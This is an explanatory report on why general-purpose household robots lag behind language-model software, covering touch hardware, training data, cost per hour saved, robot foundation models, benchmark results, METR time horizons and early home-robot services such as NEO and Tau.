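This explanation fits office work poorly. No program can reliably tell whether a letter is tactful or a business plan is wise, yet language models could write passable letters when they were still trained mostly by imitation. Mertens and colleagues also found broad improvement across text-based work, much of which has no automatic check. Feedback is probably a better explanation for why programming and mathematics have moved ahead of other cognitive work than for why letter-writing was automated before housework. The supply of data seems more important in the second case.

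### Hands, touch and safety

More data may not help if it is the wrong kind. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made this argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He was arguing against companies that were training humanoid robots on video of people at work. Brooks looked at speech recognition, image labelling and language, three fields where learning from large datasets had succeeded.

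In all three, he argues, engineers relied on older technology for recording and transmitting the right information. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Cameras preserve the layout of a scene, and writing already divides language into usable pieces. People have never developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so Brooks thinks companies cannot yet collect the data that dexterity requires.

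Human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Inference Magazine gives examples of robot hands with 17 and 94 touch sensors. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, according to the magazine, while one advanced five-fingered robot hand can carry only 4 kilograms. Most robots still use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, this is because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

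Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. She still lights the match, though, and a similar slowdown would often be acceptable in a household robot. When a reader pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job, Brooks replied that she still can't do everything other people can. Nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag by feel, for example. His argument is stronger against companies that promise robots able to do any manual job than against a robot that only has to do the laundry and wash up.

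Hausman thinks robot hardware has been good enough for years and that the bottleneck is intelligence. He says that more than a decade ago, robots controlled remotely by a person could already clean a whole house. He believes even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, provided a good test of this view in September 2025, when he proposed a set of everyday challenges for humanoid robots. At the time, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. By December, Physical Intelligence had robots with simple grippers turning a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. The average success rate was only 52%, but a version without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded.

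Holson had guessed that robots trained by demonstration were precise to within one to three centimetres. A few months later, Physical Intelligence's robots aligned a screwdriver with a tiny screw to within a millimetre. Hardware did limit them in some of Holson's tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot couldn't turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up. The robot also needed a tool to peel an orange.

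These results suggest that software is the first limit for many simple chores, since the same gripper sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. But they don't rule out Brooks's explanation. A robot without touch might wash a pan when everything goes well, then drop it when the pan slips in a way the cameras can't see. Touch could matter more for raising the success rate from 52% to 99% than for doing the task once.

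Another reader of Brooks's essay suggested that enough video might make up for missing touch, and drew a good comparison with language. Language models have largely mastered language from text alone, a success that Brooks admits surprised him. Sceptics had argued that this was impossible because machines have no experience of the things words refer to. However, the reader also noted that nobody has recordings of dexterity on the scale of the internet's text.

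Safety is another hardware problem. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions the same increases its mass eightfold, along with the energy needed to move it in the same way. The robot also has twice as far to fall, so the energy of a fall rises about sixteenfold. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, but a robot can't help someone out of bed from that distance. Wheels or a fixed base avoid much of this danger, and many chores don't require legs. Batteries should be a smaller obstacle at home, since a robot can recharge between chores.

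### The cost of an hour of housework

A company can copy a trained language model almost for free, but it has to build every robot. Brooks, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), thinks today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be to lift what people lift. Shrinking them might therefore cut the price to a quarter, but the cost of computing has fallen far more than that. Mass production could lower the price further, though each robot would still require materials and assembly.

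The cost of a robot's work also depends on how much people use it. Suppose a household pays $20,000 for a robot, keeps it for three years, and saves ten hours of chores a week:

$20,000 ÷ (10 hours × 52 weeks × 3 years) = $12.82 per human hour saved

A business might run the same machine for 20 hours a day. If it works at a third of human speed, it does about 6.7 hours of human work a day:

$20,000 ÷ (20 hours ÷ 3 × 365 days × 3 years) = $2.74 per human hour saved

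The business pays about a fifth as much per hour, even though the robot is slow.

Both figures leave out running costs. Annual repairs costing 10% of the purchase price would raise them to $16.67 and $3.56. Electricity would add only perhaps 15 cents, since a 300-watt machine would use less than one kilowatt-hour in the three hours it needs to do an hour of human work.

Supervision could cost more than the robot. Suppose the business pays a remote operator $15 an hour, and the robot needs help for six minutes of every hour it runs. Saving an hour of human work would then take 18 minutes of the operator's time, which adds $4.50. At home, if the owner spends ten minutes minding the robot for every hour of chores it does, the household's cost per hour saved rises from $12.82 to $15.38, even without repairs.

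AI output is usually much cheaper. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a 1,000-word report costs about 3 cents, or about 70 cents if the model also generates 20 times as much text while reasoning and drafting. If a person would take two hours to write the report, 70 cents works out at about 35 cents per human hour saved, not counting time spent checking the report. That is about an eighth of the busy robot's cost and less than a thirtieth of the household robot's. Harder projects, such as the AI research test, can cost far more.

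Cost can't explain why nobody sells a reliable home robot at any price. Some rich households would surely pay several times $20,000 for one, and ordinary families buy cars that stand idle most of the day. Cost better explains why commercial laundries got folding robots before most homes did. It may also have slowed research, because expensive robots mean fewer experiments and less data.

### What would close the gap

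If a shortage of data is the main problem, robots should keep improving as companies record more homes and more kinds of chore, even with the same grippers. Dyna Robotics hopes to train on ten million hours of video. If the trend from its first million hours continues, that should raise the average on its 14 tasks to about 64%. A much smaller gain would suggest that extra video adds little useful information or that something else is limiting the robots.

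If feedback matters most, progress should come from robots that can judge their own work and set up the next attempt without help. Towel folding suits this well because a robot can shake out the towel and start again. Cooking is harder to practise this way because each attempt uses up food and someone has to taste the result. Accurate simulation of friction and soft materials would also help, since robots could practise without a person resetting the task.

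Brooks's argument implies that robots will remain unreliable at many tasks until they have a much better sense of touch. Researchers could test this by asking skilled operators to do household chores through a robot, with only its cameras to guide them. Chores the operators can't do reliably probably require better hardware, while better software should be enough for the rest. A trial service that Physical Intelligence has offered since October 2026 may also provide evidence. It lets other developers run the company's models on their own robots, so if software is the main limit, improvements to those models should make many existing machines more useful at once.

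If cost is decisive, capable robots should spread first through places that can keep them busy, such as hotels, care homes and blocks of flats. The machine in the example, which runs for 20 hours a day, could do the chores of nearly five households if it could move between them. Laundry is easier to move than a robot, so many families may first benefit from automated folding by sending their clothes out.

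## Laboratory tests of robots and of software agents

Rivière and Denain found that the leading companies attempting the harder household tasks all use a robot foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to control robots in many tasks. These companies no longer write a separate program for each task. The Toyota Research Institute tested whether the broad training helps by comparing an adapted model with models each trained on a single task. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the adapted model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

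### From camera images to motor commands

Several companies start from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web to describe a scene or answer questions about it. Further training on robot recordings teaches it to produce movements as well, which makes it a vision-language-action model. Physical Intelligence published a detailed account of one, π0.7, in April 2026. It controls a robot by repeating five steps:

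1. Up to four cameras supply images from the front, both wrists and sometimes the rear. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a few earlier images, which help with tasks that require memory.
2. A planning model takes the images and the overall instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and writes the next small step in words, such as "open the fridge door".
3. A separate image generator can then draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later. Words don't specify how to grip a fridge handle, but a picture can.
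4. A smaller network, the action expert, turns all this into movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them over five rounds into a smooth sequence of 50 target positions.
5. A simple controller drives the joints to the first 15 or 25 of those positions, and the cycle starts again with new images.

Most of the company's robots move through 50 positions a second, so they carry out at most half a second of movement from each sequence.

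An earlier model, π0.5, used a single network both to choose the next step and to move the arms. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the division of labour as a product of two probabilities:

P(movements and step | images, instruction) = P(step | images, instruction) × P(movements | images, step)

The last term leaves out the original instruction. If the model chooses the wrong step, such as putting a clean plate in the sink, the part that moves the arms lacks the information to correct it.

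Training works mostly by imitation. It adjusts the model so that, given the images and instruction from a recorded demonstration, the recorded movements become more probable. Researchers trained π0.5 in two stages. In the first, they mixed recordings from many kinds of robot with captioned photographs and questions about images, and encoded movements as tokens, like words. Only 2.4% of the examples in this stage showed mobile robots doing housework. In the second stage, they added the action expert and concentrated on recordings from homes.

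Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on demonstrations of one task or letting it practise that task. This usually makes it better at the task, but every chore requires new data and training.

### Fourteen tasks and five grades

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI, judging each by the best robot, whatever its shape. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is a robot's success with homes, objects or tasks that were not in its training data. They then graded each task on their five-step scale.

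| Grade | Meaning | Household tasks | Industrial tasks | Navigation tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cook simple meals | Assemble IKEA furniture | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects | None |
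| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | Sort packages | None |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in a limited area or role | None | None | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | None | Pick and place varied items | Manoeuvre underwater |

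Robots were doing all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects. That one was warehouse picking, which Amazon's Vulcan does. Even in navigation, delivery robots worked only in small zones, and the best four-legged robots needed recharging after two hours.

Household tasks often received low grades because robots couldn't do one part of the task. No robot had taken a full bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut, although one had used a lift to carry a bag out of a building. Figure's humanoid could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start the wash, but it couldn't handle knives and forks. No robot had cleaned a kitchen from start to finish. Robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but none had made pasta or a salad.

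Robots got their best results on laundry. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items, but they took about five times as long as a person on simple items such as towels and at least ten times as long on jeans. The company's π0.6 model also folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Tidying a bedroom was the only other chore with good evidence that the skill transferred to new settings, and the robot often needed more than one try.

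Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. A home changes whenever someone buys a pan or moves a chair, and the owner will not want to retrain the robot each time. Even the successful tests left out many ordinary variations. Nobody had checked, for example, whether a robot that loads an empty dishwasher can load one that is nearly full, or deal with food that has dried onto the plate.

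The grades depend partly on how the assessment defines each task. The standard for laundry is lenient, but cooking includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. With a fixed menu, cooking might have earned a higher grade. Much of the evidence also comes from videos that companies made themselves and chose to release. A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that it can fold that shirt at least once, but not how many attempts came before. Figure's package-sorting video was more informative than most because it ran uncut for an hour.

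### Homes that were not in the training data

π0.5 was the first major test of whether a learned system could do long chores in new homes. Black and colleagues took two-armed robots on wheeled bases to three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each job lasted roughly two to five minutes, and the model worked out the steps for itself. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each home and reported consistent success. However, they gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%.

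The researchers also varied the number of homes in the household recordings, from 3 to 104, while holding the amount of data constant. Average performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of homes. The version trained on 104 homes did about as well as a version whose training included the test homes. Unfamiliar surroundings therefore probably no longer caused most of the failures on these four chores, though the robot still had to get better at the chores.

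Models trained only on household recordings did much worse than those that also learned from unrelated data, even when the recordings came from the test homes. Data from other robots improved results on every kind of test. Pictures and text from the web made no clear difference to how well the robot did chores, but they helped it identify kinds of objects that were missing from its robot data.

π0.7 went further by learning from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. Imitation normally makes this risky, because a model that copies everything ends up with an average of skilled and clumsy movements. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt asks for fast movement, top quality and no mistakes. Versions without these labels, or without recordings of earlier robots' own attempts,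 performed worse on all the tasks in that comparison.

The result was a single model that matched or came close to the company's specialist models at making espresso, building boxes, peeling vegetables and several other jobs. It folded more laundry per hour than the laundry specialist. Two months earlier, Rivière and Denain had noted that the best results on hard tasks still required fine-tuning, so this was an advance. However, these tasks were in the model's training data.

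In separate tests of transfer, Physical Intelligence ran its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. The model followed sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying items and wiping up spills, much better than its predecessors. It also folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no folding data. That robot's arms were longer and heavier and had to approach the shirt differently, but π0.7 still matched expert human operators on their own first attempts.

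The robot needed more help with entirely new jobs. It could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through each step. The researchers could then use this coaching to train the planning model, and the robot did the job alone. Coaching takes far less work than recording new movements, but somebody still has to know the steps and teach them.

Physical Intelligence designed and ran all of these tests. Outside benchmarks produce much lower scores. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford University, simulates complete household activities in realistic rooms. In its 2025 challenge, teams attempted 50 long tasks that required both moving around and using two hands. The winning entry, which built on π0.5, scored 26% even with partial credit. Stanford HAI's report gives a still lower figure, a 12% success rate on household tasks. Simulators model contact with objects imperfectly,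 so a poor score in a simulated kitchen doesn't prove that the robot would fail in a real one. The contest also took place before π0.7 came out. But BEHAVIOR's designers chose the tasks, which avoids the main weakness of company demonstrations, where the company chooses what to test.

General-purpose language models may help with the planning. Anthropic tested them as supervisors of a pretrained controller, able to veto movements that looked likely to fail. Earlier models interfered so badly that the controller lost most of its value. With the best recent models it keeps most of that value, though it still does slightly worse than it would alone on tasks it can already do. The strongest supervisors already improve results on tasks the controller can't do alone.

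### How small errors add up

A household chore is a chain of small actions, and a robot that is good at each one can still be bad at the whole. Suppose that clearing a table takes 20 steps, that the robot succeeds at each with the same probability, and that a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is that probability multiplied by itself 20 times:

- 95% per step: 0.95²⁰ = 36%
- 99% per step: 0.99²⁰ = 82%
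- 99.9% per step: 0.999²⁰ = 98%

The robot would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each step to finish the task nine times out of ten. The last few percentage points of reliability therefore matter far more than they appear to in a demonstration of a single skill.

Results also depend heavily on the scoring method. By the same arithmetic, if a missed step doesn't block the next one, a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps will score 95% for average progress but leave something undone in almost two out of three attempts. Partial credit is useful to researchers, who want to know how far the robot got, but an owner may care more about whether it completed the whole task.

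Recovery changes the sum a great deal. If the robot detects every failure and gets one more try with the same 95% chance, it fails a step only when both tries fail:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so the chance of finishing is 0.9975²⁰ = 95%

One retry per step thus raises the robot's chance of finishing from 36% to 95% without improving its manual skill. If it can recover from only half of its failures, because it doesn't notice some and others do permanent damage, the chance is about 59%. Teaching a robot to notice when it has dropped a sock may therefore help more than teaching it to drop fewer.

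Mistakes are easier to correct in some chores than in others. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again, and in the hour-long package-sorting video, Figure's robot sometimes got into difficulty but recovered. Cooking mistakes are often harder to correct, since overcooked pasta can't be restored. Breaking a glass is worse than failing to complete a step, because someone has to sweep up the pieces.

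Real failures also tend to cluster, whereas the calculation treats each step as independent. A robot that can't grip thin cutlery will fail whenever a chore involves it and perhaps do well otherwise. It will then complete more chores than the multiplication predicts, but the same households will get the failures every time.

### Time horizons for software and other work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures software agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is a measure of difficulty. Agents usually finish the tasks they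 can do several times faster than people.

If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has roughly this form for METR's software tasks:

odds of success = e^(0.6 × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))

When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are one to one. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the formula gives for tasks about a fifth as long as *h*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, likewise found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

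The household arithmetic does not fit software agents exactly. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. It is about a fifth, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

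METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of work, using published benchmark scores. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for tasks done through a computer's screen or on web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast.

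Inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, a test of computer use. The agents often had a sound plan but clicked in the wrong place, much as a robot may recognise that a shirt needs folding but fail to fold it. The jump in OSWorld scores during 2025 shows that a domain can lag far behind and then catch up quickly, at least where agents can practise easily.

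Self-driving was the only physical skill for which METR could measure a trend. If a car drove for an hour without a disengagement, meaning that the human took over or the system switched off, METR counted that as success at an hour-long task. It converted average distances between disengagements into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. The length of task that Tesla's driving system could complete doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in five years, whereas with a doubling time of seven months it would grow about 380-fold.

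METR's driving data are weak evidence that physical skills in general improve slowly. They came from Tesla owners, who may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. Driving is also navigation, so it is a poor guide to progress in handling objects. For robot arms, METR had only RLBench, a simulated test, and it used the length of the recorded demonstrations as a stand-in for the time a human would take.

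The time horizons of software agents have kept growing. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days when it enlarged its set of tasks in January. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

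Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

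Independent checks mostly support METR's trend but not its exact horizons. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of 2025's leading models fell. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon might be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

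Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose as tasks lengthened from two to 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### Clean tasks, messy work and the missing scale

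METR's software tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and most are scored automatically. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations, half-remembered decisions and knowledge of a particular company's code. A two-hour task in METR's set is therefore closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. METR also found that its agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

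*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated for the same models from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the estimation, since METR had not measured those horizons directly, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 30.

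Software agents' apparent lead over robots also narrows if people expect the same reliability from both. People would want roughly 99% from a robot that handles their crockery. On METR's curve, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than four minutes. This is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. Software agents can often be useful with lower reliability, because people lose little by discarding a program that fails its tests.

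Robot results are not directly comparable with METR's, because the robot researchers gave partial credit and chose their own tasks, while METR required complete success on tasks that it had timed with people. In the longest π0.5 trials, robots cleaned a kitchen or bedroom in 10 to 15 minutes. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so a person might do the same work in one to five minutes. If the differences in method are ignored, METR's figure of 12 hours for software agents would be about 140 to 720 times as long.

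Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem is more basic, because AI ability has no scale on which equal steps always mean equal gains, as degrees do for temperature. The time a task takes a person is a useful substitute only where longer tasks are reliably harder for the machine. METR excludes benchmarks where that relationship is too weak, such as tests of video understanding, in which models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Housework might fail the same check, since a robot vacuum can clean floors for an hour, but Physical Intelligence's gripper could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out, which takes a person a few seconds.

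## Robots at work in homes and other buildings

Robots already clean the floors of millions of homes. iRobot launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and went on to sell more than 50 million robots. The market-research firm IDC estimated that about 20 million robot vacuums were shipped worldwide in 2024. The Swedish company Husqvarna launched a solar-powered robot lawnmower even earlier, in 1995. Both kinds of machine mostly navigate. They cross a surface, steer round obstacles and return to a charger, while a brush or blade underneath cleans the floor or cuts the grass.

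### Why narrow machines won

Floors and lawns suit robots because the machine only has to cover the whole area and never has to pick up objects. Early Roombas had no map and wandered around the room, crossing some patches many times. Owners of early robot mowers laid a wire around the lawn to mark where the machine should stop. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* also counts washing machines and some litter boxes as robots, and notes that nearly all robots in homes and factories are specialised in this way.

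A robot vacuum's mistakes also do less damage. In a chore with many steps, small errors add up until the whole job fails, but a vacuum can clean on later passes what it missed on earlier ones. If it misses a random fifth of the floor each day, then after three days only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the floor has been missed every time. Repeated passes don't help with places the robot can never reach, such as the gap behind a chair. A vacuum is also light and close to the ground, so it can bump into a person or a table leg without causing harm.

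It's hard to say how much time these machines save, because the American Time Use Survey groups vacuuming with dusting, making beds and other indoor cleaning, and mowing with gardening. As a rough example, suppose a couple would otherwise vacuum for 20 minutes twice a week. If each of them does the American average of 1.99 hours of housework a day, they do about 28 hours a week between them, and a robot that took over all the vacuuming would remove 2.4% of it. If they spend ten minutes a week emptying the robot, cutting hair out of its brush and picking cables off the floor, the saving falls to 1.8%. Many owners run the robot every day, which makes their floors cleaner than before but doesn't save them any more time.

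In 2021 Amazon began selling Astro, a home robot that could navigate a house but wasn't built for a particular chore. Sold by invitation for about $1,000, it was a screen on wheels that could patrol, make video calls and carry small things, but it had no arms, so somebody had to load them. Amazon launched a version for guarding small businesses in late 2023 and withdrew it the following year. A robot that can only move around is limited to jobs that require nothing else, and homes seem to have few of those beyond cleaning floors and mowing the lawn.

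### What a NEO buyer gets

The general-purpose home robots of 2025 and 2026 are meant to do the rest of the housework. Their launch videos are a poor guide to what they can do. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), Goldberg warned that viewers can't tell whether the maker has sped up the film or hidden a human operator.

The best known is NEO, from the Californian company 1X, which opened orders on 28 October 2025. According to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*, it is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. It costs $20,000 to buy or around $500 a month to rent. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers booked 10,000 in five days, which was the company's whole production capacity for the next year. Customers could reserve one with a $200 deposit, so those bookings committed them to about $2 million rather than the full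 price of $200 million.

Deliveries have been slower. At the end of April 2026, 1X told customers that some would get their robots that year and others later, and that its own staff had priority for the robots then being made. Oitzman (2026) likewise reported that the Hayward factory was supplying robots for the company's research and for tests in employees' homes. The factory could eventually make 10,000 robots a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many customers have one.

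According to The Robot Report, NEO should be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day. These abilities would help someone who has trouble walking, but they would save most people a few minutes a day at best. For a chore the robot doesn't know, the owner can book a session with one of 1X's remote operators. The company's website shows NEO vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher, but OODA Loop noted that 1X had not said which functions would be fully autonomous.

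Journalists who tried NEO before it reached customers saw the same division of labour. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes the robot walking through a dining room and kitchen by itself, while a technician spoke for it and guided its hands. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did nothing autonomously in a test by the Wall Street Journal and sometimes fell over. Even with a person in control, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The operator presumably knew how to load a dishwasher, so part of the difficulty must lie in the robot's body or the remote controls. The software has probably improved since these visits, but they are still better evidence than a promotional film, because the reporters could ask who was moving the arms.

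Remote help also intrudes on privacy in a way that a vacuum cleaner doesn't. The operator can see inside the house through the robot's cameras, and 1X records the session to train its AI. The company offers to blur people's faces and lets owners mark rooms that the robot must not enter.

Few people have lived with a humanoid robot for long. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) recounts a talk by the historian Emily Kate Genatowski, who spent a year with one. The robot weighed 60 kilograms and smashed crockery, and no company would insure it. One household is too small a sample to show how often humanoids break things, but other owners could easily have the same trouble getting insurance.

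Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid and blames the robot's hands, durability and AI. This lends some support to Brooks's view of hardware, since Tesla has strong reason to take the opposite view.

### A cleaner with a remote pilot

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sells cleaning visits by humanoid robots rather than the robots themselves. It began cleaning homes in the city in late July 2026, charging $30 an hour. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes the venture as a bet that humanoids can handle the clutter that earlier machines could not. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told ABC News that current AI can't fully control a humanoid and that a person operates each robot from a central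 location, with help from AI.

In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Koch said that the robot did not know how to climb stairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly directed it. By November, his co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, was saying that it could vacuum and mop without human help. The robot may have improved in those three months, or the two founders may have meant different things by "help". To make beds and fold laundry, the robot still had to copy the movements of a human pilot, which sensors relayed to it.

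*MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the fullest account of what a customer gets, by an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked without at first revealing her job. On the first visit the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed overheating in the remote operator's equipment and didn't charge. The second visit went better. The robot cleaned thoroughly but slowly, though it left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then, perhaps 15 a week. Koch hopes to reach 1,000 a week in 2027.

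PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, and that its robots will not use ladders, work outdoors or handle medication or cash. The service can still save the customer time, because the adult can do something else during the visit.

Whether it saves anyone's time overall is another matter. A robot that takes three times as long as a human cleaner, with an operator in control throughout, uses three hours of human work to do one. In general, if a robot takes *k* times as long as a person, an operator must attend to it for less than 1/*k* of its running time before it saves any labour at all:

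- three times as long: less than 33% of the time
- five times as long: less than 20%
- ten times as long: less than 10%

Until Tau gets below that line, it has moved cleaning work to an office instead of automating it. Remote work could still be useful, since operators don't have to travel between homes and could live where wages are lower.

The original price probably did not cover the costs either. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, or $16.67 a visit if it makes 1,000 one-hour visits a year for three years. An operator paid $15 an hour raises the cost to $31.67 a visit, before repairs or transport. Tau now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit. The cleanings also supply recordings for training its AI, and these recordings may be worth more to the company than the fees. Koch expects to phase out the operators in 2028 or 2029.

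A competitor, Gatsby, charges $150 per cleaning in San Francisco and plans to use whichever company's humanoid works best. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* notes that Gatsby promises to replace anything the robot breaks but has not fully explained what its remote operators can see or what data it stores.

### What easier settings remove

Homes combine three difficulties for robots: the objects and rooms vary, people are close by, and the robot has to touch things. In each setting where robots have succeeded, somebody had already removed at least one of these difficulties.

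| Setting | Variety | People nearby | Contact with objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot vacuum | Rooms differ, but only the floor matters | Yes, but the machine is too small to do much harm | Brush and suction only |
| Commercial towel folding | One kind of flat item at a fixed table | Trained staff | Yes, with soft cloth |
| Warehouse picking | Thousands of products in standard bins | Kept out of the robot's area | Yes |
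| Driverless taxi | Streets differ, within a mapped area | Yes, and a collision can kill | None, apart from the road |
| General home robot | Nearly everything differs | Yes, including children | Yes, with almost anything |

DYNA's towel-folding machines still face the hardest of the three difficulties, contact with soft material, but almost no variety. The customer needs the same motion thousands of times, and a bad fold wastes only a few seconds. The scale is still small. Rivière and Denain report 200,000 towels folded over three months for ten clients, or about 220 a day for each client. If a worker takes 15 seconds to fold a towel, that is less than an hour of human work per site per day. A busy site could be doing far more, since some clients may have started late or used the machines only part of the time.

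Weave Robotics gives its robots slightly more varied work. *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* describes seven of its stationary machines folding clothes autonomously for San Francisco laundromats, at about 90 seconds a T-shirt. Someone still has to bring the clothes to the machine and take them away, which is routine in a laundromat but a good part of the chore in a home.

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most of these robots carry shelves or carts and don't handle individual products. Vulcan, the arm that does, can handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item Amazon stocks, and employees handle the rest. A warehouse can send the items Vulcan can't handle to a person at the next station, but if a household robot had similar limits, the residents would have to finish the tidying themselves.

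Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, provided about 15 million driverless taxi rides in 2025. Its cars work on city streets full of people and surprises, but the right action in driving is almost always to avoid contact, and roads have lanes, signs and rules, which kitchens lack. Even with these advantages, the project that Google began in 2009 did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020.

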